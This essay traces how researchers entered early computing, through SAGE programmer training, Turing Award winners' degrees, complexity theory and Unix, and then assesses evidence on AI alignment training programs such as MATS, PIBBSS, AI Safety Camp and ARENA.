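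Companies also needed programmers, and so few existed that they had to train their own. *Building Castles in the Air*, an essay on this period, begins with advertisements that IBM placed in newspapers and *Scientific American* in 1956, asking the public for help with the shortage.

### Eight weeks to become a programmer

The most urgent demand for programmers came from SAGE, a network of computers that tracked aircraft by radar and guided fighters toward Soviet bombers. The Air Force decided to build it in 1954. The whole country had about 200 experienced programmers in 1955, according to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of the company that took over most of SAGE's programming. Early estimates suggested that SAGE would need about 100 programmers, but by 1959 it had more than 800.

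IBM taught the first recruits in an eight-week course on programming the SAGE computer, and from January 1957 they got another eight weeks on the SAGE programs. Each day they had six hours of lectures, two hours of study with instructors, and homework. By the end of the second week they were running simple programs. Between 1955 and 1957, 700 of the company's employees took this training.

Recruiters looked for logical minds and a background in mathematics or science, and tested applicants' reasoning and temperament. When the company later compared the trainees' results, people with degrees in mathematics or physical science had slightly better grades than others, but those without any degree did as well as those with one. Jacobs (1986), in *The SAGE Air Defense System*, gives a similar account from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where he helped to run the programming. He and his colleagues had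 assumed that only engineers could become expert programmers, but they couldn't find enough, so they also took mathematicians, musicians and psychologists. They ended up with almost as many competent programmers as they would have expected from engineers alone.

This is decent evidence that newcomers to programming didn't need a particular degree. It is weaker evidence that their education made no difference, because they had all already passed the same tests, and musicians who pass a test of logical reasoning aren't typical of musicians in general.

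The short course was enough partly because experienced people had made the work easier. They divided the system into small programs and wrote tools totaling about 40,000 instructions. One of these was a shared table of data that let a programmer refer to an item by name without knowing where the computer stored it. Another let people test their programs inside the machine. Baum says the novices produced the programs on schedule with few hitches, but Jacobs remembers having to tell the Air Force himself that the programs would be about a year late, which probably makes him the better witness.

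SAGE therefore shows that a few experts can quickly train hundreds of people to carry out a design, but not that eight weeks can produce research leads, the people who generate and choose research ideas. A programmer on the project counted as "experienced" after finishing one program, and many moved on to supervising recruits at that point.

Half of the trainees left the company within four years, and 70% within seven. Those who left most often mentioned money, since other companies might pay twice as much, but a company survey found that they also wanted more varied work. Most seem to have stayed in the computer industry. Nobody appears to have followed them systematically, so their research careers cannot be traced. Jacobs says his own group published little compared with research organizations.

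A few individuals did go into research, but they were not typical trainees. Les Earnest, later executive officer of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, had been a system designer on SAGE, according to the Computer History Museum (2017). Richard Jeffrey, a logician who was hired after some confusion about what a "logical designer" was, later became a professor of philosophy at Princeton. Irving Reed, a mathematician in the same group, couldn't find a place for himself in the routine engineering. In 1960 he and Gustave Solomon published a method of correcting errors in data that engineers later used for compact discs and space probes. This work, his best known, drew heavily on mathematical training that SAGE could do without.

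### Departments of their own

Stanford's department opened in 1965 under George Forsythe, who headed it until his death in 1972, according to SIAM's *Remembering George Forsythe*. He had taken the older route into the field, training in another discipline first. IEEE Computer Society's *George Elmer Forsythe* lists a doctorate in mathematics in 1941, wartime work as an Air Force meteorologist, and nine years at an institute for numerical analysis, the study of methods for calculating approximate answers.

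Forsythe (1967), in *What to Do Till the Computer Scientist Comes*, counted about 30 computer science departments in the United States and Canada. He thought the field needed its own departments because neither mathematicians nor engineers would study computers well if they were in charge. Mathematicians valued general theorems, while the main questions about computers were economic, such as how to trade speed against accuracy and cost.

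Forsythe's figures for Stanford's graduate students are the most direct evidence from the time on who could start research early. About half worked on programming languages and systems, 40% on artificial intelligence, and only 10% on numerical mathematics. Forsythe thought the first two areas had more exciting problems that students could solve, and that they required less prior education, so students could begin original research younger. He had little reason to exaggerate, since numerical mathematics was his own subject and was losing students to the other two.

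Raj Reddy received the first doctorate from Stanford's computer science department in 1966 for work on computer speech recognition, according to Stanford Magazine's *If You Love What Computers Can Do, Thank These Folks*. Students like him could do their first serious research in the new field, under supervisors who had mostly trained in other fields.

### Mathematics first, or computing from the start?

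In 1968 a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, published a model degree called Curriculum 68. Undergraduates would learn to program in their first course and study calculus, linear algebra and probability alongside their computing courses. The curriculum was a compromise, and people with differing views soon criticized it.

Hamming (1969), in *One Man's View of Computer Science*, wanted students to get more practical training. Friends in industry kept telling him that computer science graduates couldn't finish anything on time and wrote clever programs that didn't work. He blamed this partly on teachers with the instincts of pure mathematicians. In his proposed curriculum, every student would have to design, build, debug and document a sizable piece of software, and would fail if it was bad. Students would also need a strong minor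 in a subject other than mathematics or computing, so that they had a field to apply computing to.

Despite these complaints, Hamming concluded that it was better to teach "too much mathematics rather than too little." He had earlier argued that a strong mathematical requirement would shut out many of the best people, since many highly regarded programmers knew little formal mathematics. He changed his mind because computers now had to divide their time and memory among many jobs, which raised problems that cleverness alone wouldn't solve. He also believed that few people learn much new mathematics after thirty. He was still unhappy that the requirement would exclude some people who would have done well.

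The point about age is the strongest part of his case, although he gave no evidence for it. If mathematics is harder to learn late than programming, students should learn it first, even if they need both equally. SAGE had already shown that adults could learn to program in a couple of months.

Forsythe also put mathematics ahead of computing. He ranked it with natural language as one of the two most valuable tools a student could acquire, because such tools last a lifetime, and put computer science third. But he didn't think mathematics courses prepared people to compute, as the title of *Pitfalls in Computation, or Why a Math Book Isn't Enough* suggests. The equation x² − 100,000x + 1 = 0 shows the problem. The smaller solution is about 0.00001, and the textbook formula for it is

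x = (100,000 − √(100,000² − 4)) / 2

The square root is 99,999.99998. A computer that keeps eight digits rounds this to 100,000.00, subtracts, and gets zero. The formula is correct, so a student who knew only the mathematics would have no reason to distrust it.

Donald Knuth, a mathematician who became one of the best-known computer scientists, compared how the two fields think in *Algorithms in Modern Mathematics and Computer Science* (Knuth, 1980) by examining the reasoning in sample pages from mathematics books. He found a lot of overlap, but mathematicians paid little attention to two things that computer scientists use all the time: how much work a procedure takes, and quantities whose values change as it runs. He sampled only a handful of pages, but if he was right, a mathematician entering computing had a limited amount to learn, which would help explain why so many managed it.

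Edsger Dijkstra took the most extreme position. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he proposed that the first programming course should be a course in formal mathematics. Students would prove that each program met its specification. To keep them from testing their programs instead, the university would make sure the programming language didn't run on any of its computers.

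He explained the reason with a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. There are a huge number of arrangements, so it is much quicker to notice that every domino covers one black square and one white one than to try them all. The missing corners are the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so no arrangement will work. Running a program on a few inputs is like trying a few arrangements, whereas a proof covers every possible input.

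The argument works well for puzzles and for short programs with an exact specification. Critics replied that people building a large system often don't know exactly what they want until they have run a first version. Dijkstra reported that hundreds of freshmen a year had successfully taken such a course, but he didn't compare their later work with anyone else's. None of these four had such a comparison. Hamming noted that teachers often try to turn students into copies of themselves.

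### Who won the Turing Award

The ACM has given the Turing Award, the nearest thing to a Nobel Prize in computing, every year since 1966. The table covers all 81 winners through the 2025 award. It groups them by when they finished their last degree, because it is often unclear when someone entered the field. Edgar Codd, for example, joined IBM in 1949 but finished his doctorate in 1965.

| Subject of doctorate | Before 1950 | 1950s | 1960s | 1970 or later |
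|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Physics and other natural sciences | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Electrical engineering | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Computer science | 0 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Political science or administration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No doctorate | 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 24 | 24 | 29 |

Some of these entries are matters of judgment. The only computer science doctorate from the 1950s is Dijkstra's, which was about programming a computer but came before there were any computer science departments. Joint doctorates in electrical engineering and computer science count as computer science from 1970 on. Dennis Ritchie wrote a thesis at Harvard but never received the degree, so he counts as having no doctorate. The table has 58 doctorates among the 72 winners up to 2019, while Shangguan and colleagues found 61, and Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2021) found 60 in *Turing Award elites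 revisited*.

Of the 52 Turing Award winners who finished their education before 1970, 13 had no doctorate. Of the 29 who finished later, only Tim Berners-Lee, who studied physics and later invented the World Wide Web, had none. Scientific American's *Turing Award genealogy* notes that every winner of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, has had a doctorate. Early computing was unusually open to people without research training, but that had largely ended by the 1970s, at least for future prizewinners.

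The 29 winners in the last column are the ones to compare, since nearly all of them started graduate study after about 1965, when they could choose either route. Of these, 23 took doctorates in computer science. Two others, Jack Dongarra and Allen Emerson, had degrees in applied mathematics but wrote theses on computing. Only four had first trained to research level in another subject:

- Leslie Lamport, in mathematics
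- Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM who shared the 2025 award for founding work on quantum information, according to t2informatik's *Turing Award*
- Pat Hanrahan, in biophysics
- Andrew Yao, who finished a physics doctorate and then took a second one in computer science

Nobody knows how many people took each route, so the winners' backgrounds don't show that field-trained researchers did better. If twenty times as many new researchers trained in computer science as entered from other fields, four of the 29 winners would be a strong result for the entrants.

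MIT's *Turing Award winners, and the degress they received* covers eight of the Turing Award winners who earned computer science doctorates in the 1970s. As undergraduates, six had studied mathematics, one physics and one electrical engineering. Shangguan and colleagues found only three winners up to 2019 who had majored in computer science as undergraduates, and all three had a second major. The usual path was a few years of mathematics followed by research training in the new field. Those years were foundational training, but much shorter than a doctorate in mathematics. Many of these students had little choice, because few universities offered an undergraduate degree in computing when they started.

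Prizes are also a weak measure because they come late. Jin and colleagues found a median of 28 years between a winner's first publication and the award, rising to about 40 for recent winners, so many people who trained in the 1980s may still be waiting. But the award does recognize some work that a count of papers would miss. Of the ten winners with the fewest publications, eight worked in industry and half had no doctorate.

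### A theory built on mathematics

Complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a problem requires, is a clearer example of what outside training contributed. It drew heavily on mathematical logic. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve certain problems. Forsythe wrote in 1967 that researchers needed to know how long computers would take to solve the problems they could solve, but had only a few results.

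Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had published one of the most important in 1965. Hartmanis had written his thesis on an abstract branch of algebra and Stearns on game theory, so both were entrants from another field. They proved that giving a computer enough extra time always lets it solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Their proof adapted an argument that Georg Cantor had used in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. In outline, it goes like this:

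1. List all the programs that answer yes or no within a given time limit.
2. Write a new program that, when it receives the number 1, runs the first program on that number and gives the opposite answer. For the number 2 it does the same with the second program, and so on.
3. The new program disagrees with every program on the list at least once, so no program on the list solves the same problem.
4. It needs more time than the limit, because it has to imitate the others, but the extra time it needs is itself limited.

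In 1971 Stephen Cook used logic in a different way, to study problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as making a timetable. He showed how to write the checking process for any such problem as a logical formula, which some choice of true and false values satisfies exactly when the problem has a solution. A fast method for solving these formulas would therefore solve every problem of this kind quickly. Trying every choice is impractical, since a formula with only 50 variables has about 10¹⁵. The next year Richard Karp showed that 21 familiar problems, many of them about networks and scheduling, were just as hard.

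Cook's doctorate was in mathematics, but his thesis was already about how long computations take, so he was a field-trained researcher in a mathematics department. He and Hartmanis needed much the same mathematics, and it seems to have mattered little whether they learned it before or during their first research on computing. Mathematicians didn't always appreciate the work. Berkeley's mathematics department let Cook go in 1970, the year before his famous result, which somewhat supports Forsythe's case for separate departments.

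### A system built by trial

Unix, the ancestor of the operating systems in most smartphones and servers, had a very different origin. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Kenneth Lane Thompson*, Ken Thompson took a master's degree at Berkeley in 1966 and went straight to Bell Laboratories. The laboratory was then working with MIT and General Electric on Multics, an ambitious system to let many people use one computer at once.

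Bell Laboratories gave up on Multics in 1969. Thompson found a small, little-used computer and wrote the first version of Unix, a much simpler system, on it in about three weeks, by his own account. Dennis Ritchie joined him and later designed the programming language C. The Computer History Museum describes Unix as a scaled-down Multics for the smaller machines then becoming available, and says that rewriting it in C allowed it to run on many kinds of hardware.

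One of the best ideas in Unix was to make programs small and let users connect them. To find the most common words in a document, a user can connect one program that splits the text into words, a second that sorts them, a third that counts the repeats, and a fourth that puts the counts in order. Each program passes its output to the next, so nobody has to write a special program for the task. Thompson and his colleagues learned which arrangements worked by using the system every day.

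Thompson and Ritchie came to Unix with several years' experience of a large system that had become too complicated. Neither needed a research career in another discipline to build it. Ritchie had studied physics and then the theory of computable functions, but little of either is visible in Unix. They did borrow from mathematics where it was useful. Thompson's method of searching text for patterns used a notation that the logician Stephen Kleene had invented in the 1950s, which Thompson could learn without training as a logician.

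### How cheaply a beginner could test an idea

Computing was closer to phage research than to the study of protein structure in how quickly researchers got results. A phage experiment could give an answer overnight, while Max Perutz needed 23 years to reach a rough structure of hemoglobin. A programmer with a computer could often find out within a day that an idea was wrong, without a supervisor's help. This quick feedback could therefore replace some of the judgment that a researcher in another field acquires through long training. Like SAGE training, the phage course got newcomers started quickly, but most of its students were already researchers, whereas many SAGE trainees had never heard of programming.

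Researchers needed access to a computer, which was very scarce at first. The United States had fewer than a hundred computers in 1950 and more than 40,000 by 1967. Large systems remained expensive even when small experiments were cheap. A 1955 estimate put the cost of the SAGE programs at about $55 per instruction, so a beginner could hardly test an idea about how to organize a million instructions.

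A test also showed only whether a program worked on the inputs the programmer had tried. It couldn't show whether the program would work on every possible input, which was Dijkstra's concern, or whether it was worth writing, which was closer to Hamming's. Complexity theorists could answer the first question with proofs, and systems builders soon got an answer to the second from users. Early specialization was less risky in computing than in molecular biology mainly because beginners got quick and reliable answers. Beginners would have much less of that protection in a field where researchers disagree about whether an experiment has succeeded.

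## AI alignment programs: who enters and what becomes of them

Researchers in AI alignment often disagree about whether an experiment, or even a whole method, has succeeded. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) mentioned serious disagreement about whether training models on human feedback, one of the best-known alignment methods, has been good or bad for safety. Some of the field's theories are about systems that nobody has built yet, so nobody can test them directly.

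Most alignment researchers work on current models. Some study how a model works inside (interpretability), some test whether it can do dangerous things (capability evaluations), and some design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them (AI control). People in the field often use "AI safety" to mean alignment and related work on security and policy, and several figures below cover that wider group.

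AI alignment is a very young field. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, looked at 17 programs that train people for it, and the oldest dates from 2018. ARENA, which teaches a five-week technical course in London, must keep rewriting its materials because current techniques can become obsolete within months. Yet Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects technical research programs to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026.

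### How a MATS fellowship works

A MATS fellow spends twelve weeks on a research project under a mentor, usually an established researcher at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute. The autumn 2026 cohort got ten weeks because MATS was moving to three cohorts a year.

Many fellows then stay for an extension. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 program continued for six months. In 2024, the extension lasted four months, and 36 of the 50 fellows who applied got in. MATS reported that almost all of them wanted to continue because they felt they had only just built up momentum. They had started projects in the first ten weeks but were far from having publishable results.

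MATS selects people who are nearly ready to do research rather than trying to train complete beginners. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues, who worked for MATS, wrote that learning to contribute to the field usually takes years. They therefore found it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from nothing. The summer 2026 program had some 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers.

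### What alumni do afterwards

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40%, and a doctorate for 20%. At the time, 78% of respondents were working on alignment (49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently).

Of the 72 alumni who answered the survey, 56 (78%) were working on alignment. Those 72 were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 in all. The true share was therefore between 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, and 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%.

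Since starting at MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where anyone can publish. MATS also reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The 78% figure is hard to interpret because it combines both answers, and someone who answered "possibly" may still think the publication would probably have happened anyway.

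Thirty percent of respondents said they would have come without a stipend, which casts more doubt on how much difference the program made. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment anyway, so MATS may be reporting a selection effect as an effect of the fellowship.

MATS later claimed that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, a broader category than alignment, and that 10% had co-founded organizations in the field. It gave these figures in a call for applications without describing its method. MATS had said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, so the 80% may depend less on who answers surveys. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found a similar share among more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but calls the result "more directional than a conclusion." Żurek thinks the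 figure for all such fellowships could well be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

The 2024 extension had more mixed results. MATS contacted the 36 participants about five months later and got 18 replies. Eleven of the 18 were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no paid position. Most had hoped to join an existing safety organization, but MATS found no clear case of someone planning to join a leading AI company and then doing so. Going on to a doctorate seemed easier, and 22% were doing one. For these people, the fellowship came before long academic training instead of replacing it.

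MATS tracks its alumni's papers, so publication rates by cohort don't depend on surveys. The table uses counts from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* and places each fellow in the last stage they attended.

| Cohort | Published, among those who left after the main program | Published, among those who stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
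| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | Not yet complete |

The rates at the bottom are low mostly because the latest fellows had only a few months to publish before the count in May 2026. Across the four earlier cohorts, 75% of fellows who stayed for the extension had published, compared with 59% of those who left. Longer training may have helped, but in 2024 fellows needed a mentor's endorsement and a good research plan to get into the extension, so those who stayed were already more likely to publish.

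According to MATS, the 123 alumni who chose to answer a 2025 survey most often credited the program with better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). If much of the benefit comes from résumés and references, fellows may find jobs more easily without having become much better at research.

### Who gets in

MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses published in May 2026, covers how MATS selects fellows and how they do afterwards. It is the most detailed public source on the backgrounds of people entering alignment, but it is unsigned, and the text of some analyses contradicts the accompanying tables, which are probably more reliable.

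For its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, MATS used a language model to help score each applicant to the empirical research track. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then adjusted the research skills part according to how close the applicant's experience was to the mentors' work. Directly relevant experience counted in full, experience in an adjacent area at 0.85, and experience in a distant area at 0.60.

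Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, and a particle physicist gets 9 for research skills and 6 for everything else, for an overall score of 7.5. If MATS considers her field distant, her research score falls to 5.4 and her overall score to 5.7, below that of a student with directly relevant experience who scored 6 on everything. The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants went on to the final stage, so the adjustment could easily keep out some strong researchers from other fields.

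The 0.60 is an assumption about how well research skills carry over. MATS couldn't check whether researchers from distant fields did worse, because when the analyses appeared, the tenth cohort had only just started and its mentors had not yet rated anyone.

Mentors made the final choice, and they valued different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each part of an applicant's score related to the chance that at least one mentor in a research area ranked them. The table gives these estimates as odds ratios, so a value of 2 means that applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on that skill had twice the odds of being ranked, if their other scores were the same.

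| Skill | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, adjusted for relevance | 2.25 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| Software engineering | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| Mathematics | 3.19 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| Soft skills | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.58 |

Interpretability mentors gave the most weight to mathematics, which made up only 7% of the overall score that applicants had to pass first. MATS describes the weight on mathematics in control and oversight as strongly negative in the text, but its table shows a small positive one. These estimates are rough because interpretability mentors ranked only 41 of 604 applicants, and many applicants were left out of the calculation because their scores were incomplete.

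The MATS result is a reason for students who want to work on interpretability to study mathematics first. It is a weaker reason to do a doctorate in mathematics, since MATS scored mathematical skill rather than degrees. The result also shows what mentors look for, which may differ from what makes a good researcher.

The applicants have mostly become more educated. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share with doctorates rising from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, while the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. MATS describes the opposite trend in its text. For the tenth cohort it gives 8% with doctorates, but the figures for that cohort add up to only 75%. Many of the missing quarter may have doctorates, so the apparent drop from 28% to 8% is unreliable.

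### Does their background predict how they do?

Mentors rate their fellows on skill in the research area, how well they carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well information from applications predicted the average of these ratings. This information included education level and coding test results. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, it also included reviewers' scores for past publications, independence, technical ability and motivation.

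| Cohort | Fellows | Share of the variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% |

MATS says that applications explain less than 25% of the variance, but this is true only of the seventh cohort. Even 34% is probably an overestimate, because a statistical model with several predictors and few people will fit some of the variation by chance. The model for the seventh cohort seems to have had five predictors, and five columns of random numbers would on average explain about 9% of the variance among 57 people. Education and the coding test therefore predicted essentially nothing in that cohort. The extra information in the later cohorts probably did help, but it concerned what applicants had done and how independently they worked.

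The mentors' ratings could hide a real benefit of doctoral training because they cover only people who got in, and applicants without a doctorate presumably needed some other strength, such as an impressive project. Selection can have the same effect in comparisons among elite scientists. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on all four.

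Selectors' beliefs can differ greatly from the results, as they did with the coding test. In 2024 yams and colleagues wrote that, of two applicants with the same score, the one who finished faster was the stronger experimental researcher. By 2026 MATS had found in three cohorts that the test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them.

Past publications were the most consistent predictor of whether a fellow would publish after the program. However, MATS recorded reviewers' scores for past publications only in the eighth and ninth cohorts, and its model used data on 108 people, 23 of whom published afterwards. Overall, the models would rank a fellow who later published above one who didn't about three times in four. MATS tested the models on the same fellows it had used to build them, so they would do worse with new applicants.

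Unsurprisingly, people who have published go on to publish. This result favors previous research experience of some kind, but it does not show whether an alignment paper is better preparation than a chemistry paper. It also does not show who gains most from training. Among the doctors who applied to the NIH program, those who had published nothing gained at least as much from it as the others.

### What employers want

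MATS has twice interviewed people who lead or fund AI safety work. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews and sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop new ideas by linking theory with experiments, and often start research agendas.
- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and decide what to try next.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects.

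Connectors and experienced Iterators are closest to research leads. Employers mostly wanted Iterators, because safety teams at the large AI companies had long lists of experiments they hadn't run and small organizations usually had a founder with an agenda. Growing organizations of 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers more. Few employers wanted another Connector unless that person had an excellent record. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

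Yams and colleagues also describe how each type develops. Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as engineers in industry or academia, but could still need six months or more to learn what alignment work required. Connectors were nearly impossible to hire from outside the field, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety was to spend a lot of time doing it and regularly argue with others in the field.

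This is nearly the opposite of the usual argument for foundational training, which holds that outsiders bring the original ideas and people trained in the field work out the details. Someone could plausibly need years of contact with alignment problems to judge which are worth solving. But the evidence is a set of anonymous opinions, summarized by an organization that trains people inside the field, and yams and colleagues had no data on the careers of Connectors.

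In late 2025 MATS held another 23 interviews. Employers still wanted people who could run experiments on existing agendas, but they were short of senior researchers who could choose directions and manage others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organizations hired mainly people who needed little supervision. They also found that a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a fellow could do well without close guidance.

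This shortage is somewhat at odds with the surplus of would-be Connectors in 2024. The likely explanation is that many newcomers want to set agendas but few have the experience to do it well. MATS concluded that training more agenda-setters might help the field more than training more people to work on existing agendas. Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work.

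Employers may be wrong about this. Their predictions about future needs conflicted in 2024, and MATS has not systematically checked how its earlier findings held up. If employers are right, a newcomer who learns only to run experiments quickly is preparing for the part of the job that AI is most likely to take over. Judgment would then matter more, but whether a student should develop it in a doctorate or in alignment itself is part of the dispute over how much time is left.

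### Bringing in researchers from other fields

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits people who nearly fit the definition of an entrant from another field. Its three-month summer fellowship matches researchers, who usually have a doctorate or are close to one, with mentors in alignment. According to PIBBSS, the first 20 fellows, in 2022, included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists, four people from physics or complex systems, and three biologists.

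The organizers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. They were disappointed by how little the fellows wrote up during the program, which they blamed partly on the academic habit of aiming for full papers. Fellows also had trouble applying ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to current AI systems because they didn't know enough about machine learning. These are difficulties one would expect from the pivot penalty.

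Fellows with little research experience struggled more, and PIBBSS became less willing to accept them. PIBBSS reported that in 2023 the average fellow had about three more years of research experience and the organizers were considerably happier with the results. This is some of the best evidence from alignment that research training elsewhere helps. But that year PIBBSS also brought the fellows together for six weeks and required three progress reports, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from experience.

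Some fellows did use knowledge from their earlier fields. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed changes to liability law that would make AI companies pay for the risks they create. Matthew Clarke, a 2024 fellow from biomedical research, studied the features that interpretability researchers extract from language models and found that they tend to occur together instead of independently. PIBBSS considered this an important insight for interpretability. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician, extended a statistical theory of how models learn. But one fellow in 2023 learned that methods from computational neuroscience did not simply carry over to AI models.

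Ryan Kidd of MATS, in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, also credits the program with helping experienced academics develop new approaches to AI safety. His view is useful because he runs a program with a different philosophy, though he had also decided to fund PIBBSS. His examples and the ones above are the closest thing the field has to evidence about originality. But organizers or funders selected them all as successes, and neither PIBBSS nor Kidd compares them with the best work of people who trained in alignment from the start.

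### Programs for newcomers

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project for a few weeks or months. Its organizers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, a conflict of interest that Arb disclosed.

Arb looked up the publications of all 101 participants in three camps, so this part of the assessment doesn't depend on who answered a survey. Twenty-one had published on AI for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Many of the 21 were therefore probably not new to research.

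Arb's own survey was much less useful because only 24 of 249 people replied. Four of them (17%) said the camp had been decisive in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the share of all 249 would be less than 2%.

ARENA teaches programming and machine-learning techniques instead of supervising research, but it says it is not truly entry-level. Of the 26 people who finished its course in June 2026, 12 had doctorates or were working toward them, in subjects that included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and eight had already worked on AI safety. They rated their own skill in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, at 3.0 out of 10 before the course and 6.0 afterwards.

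On average, they thought learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. If that is about right, a good programmer can learn the field's basic techniques in under three months, which is little time for someone entering from physics. That person would still have to learn which problems matter, which probably takes longer.

Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in the field waiting for them, but all six had arranged them before the course. Eight people in the ARENA 5.0 cohort had job offers at the end, most of which also dated from before the course. A program that simply counted alumni with jobs would take credit for jobs arranged beforehand.

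| Program | People | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 20 researchers from other fields | 6 to 10 made interesting progress | Organizers |
| AI Safety Camp, three camps | 101, mostly newcomers | 21 first published on AI afterwards; 8 plausibly changed careers | Outside assessors |
| ARENA, June 2026 | 26, nearly half at doctoral level | 6 had jobs, all agreed beforehand | Participants |
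| MATS extension, 2024 | 36, of whom 18 replied | 11 were working full-time on AI safety | Participants |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the programs because they measure different things and some programs are much harder to get into than others. One commenter on Arb's assessment recalled that AI Safety Camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018 and MATS about 3% in 2023. A program that takes almost everyone will have a lower success rate even if it helps its participants just as much.

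The records suggest that previous research experience is useful in all of these programs. They don't clearly show whether experience in an established discipline or in alignment is more useful.

### The comparisons nobody has made

None of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters examined has published results for a comparison group, and only two give a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. Several evaluations have asked participants what would have happened without the program, but participants can't really know.

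Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who just got in with people who just missed. Applicants within a point or two of the cutoff should be much alike, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program. The programs already have the scores and could look up applicants' jobs and publications eighteen months later without running a survey. Azoulay and colleagues used unsuccessful applicants in a similar way to study the doctors who went to the NIH.

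Selectors may be unable to tell the near misses from the successes. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and again later. Of the two who did best, one had at first seemed only somewhat above average and the other below average.

Kidd answered that the mentors, who choose the fellows, are volunteers who want to work with the best people available, and that MATS should not accept a worse cohort when there may be so little time. This is a serious objection to admitting people by lottery, as other commenters had suggested, but not to looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected. Another commenter pointed out that most of a program's value may come from its two or three best participants, and that studying people near the cutoff would reveal little about those participants.

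Even a good study of this kind would measure the effect of a fellowship, not of what fellows did beforehand. To measure the effect of earlier training, MATS would have to report results separately for fellows with different backgrounds. Its public tables don't do this, although MATS has each fellow's education level, past publications, mentor ratings and later papers. Education level alone would not be enough, because it doesn't distinguish a doctorate in physics from one on language models.

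MATS has now trained enough fellows to make it worth comparing those with doctorates to those without. It had trained 446 by the time it recruited for summer 2026. If a fifth of them had doctorates, as in the 2024 survey, MATS could reliably detect a gap of about 16 percentage points between the two groups' publication rates. Detecting a smaller gap would require several programs to combine their data, and splitting the doctorates by subject would require even more people.

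Originality would be harder to measure because most alumni's papers are too recent to judge by citations. Experienced researchers could instead judge the originality of a sample of the work without knowing who wrote it, or count the research agendas each group started that other teams later took up. No program has published either comparison for people with different training.

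## The argument for specializing at once when time is short

Without data that compare training routes, people in alignment mostly argue from AI timelines, which are estimates of how many years remain before AI systems transform or take over the work in question. In the business press, Fore (2025) reports a blunt version of this argument in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*. Jad Tarifi, who founded an AI company, says that long degrees make little sense because AI will catch up before the students graduate.

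A simple version of Jones's calculation of lifetime output makes the argument easier to judge. Suppose that five years of training doubles what someone produces per year, and that human research will matter for T more years. If one unit is what an untrained person produces in a year, starting now yields T units. Training first yields

2 × (T − 5)

or nothing if T is less than five. The two routes break even at ten years.

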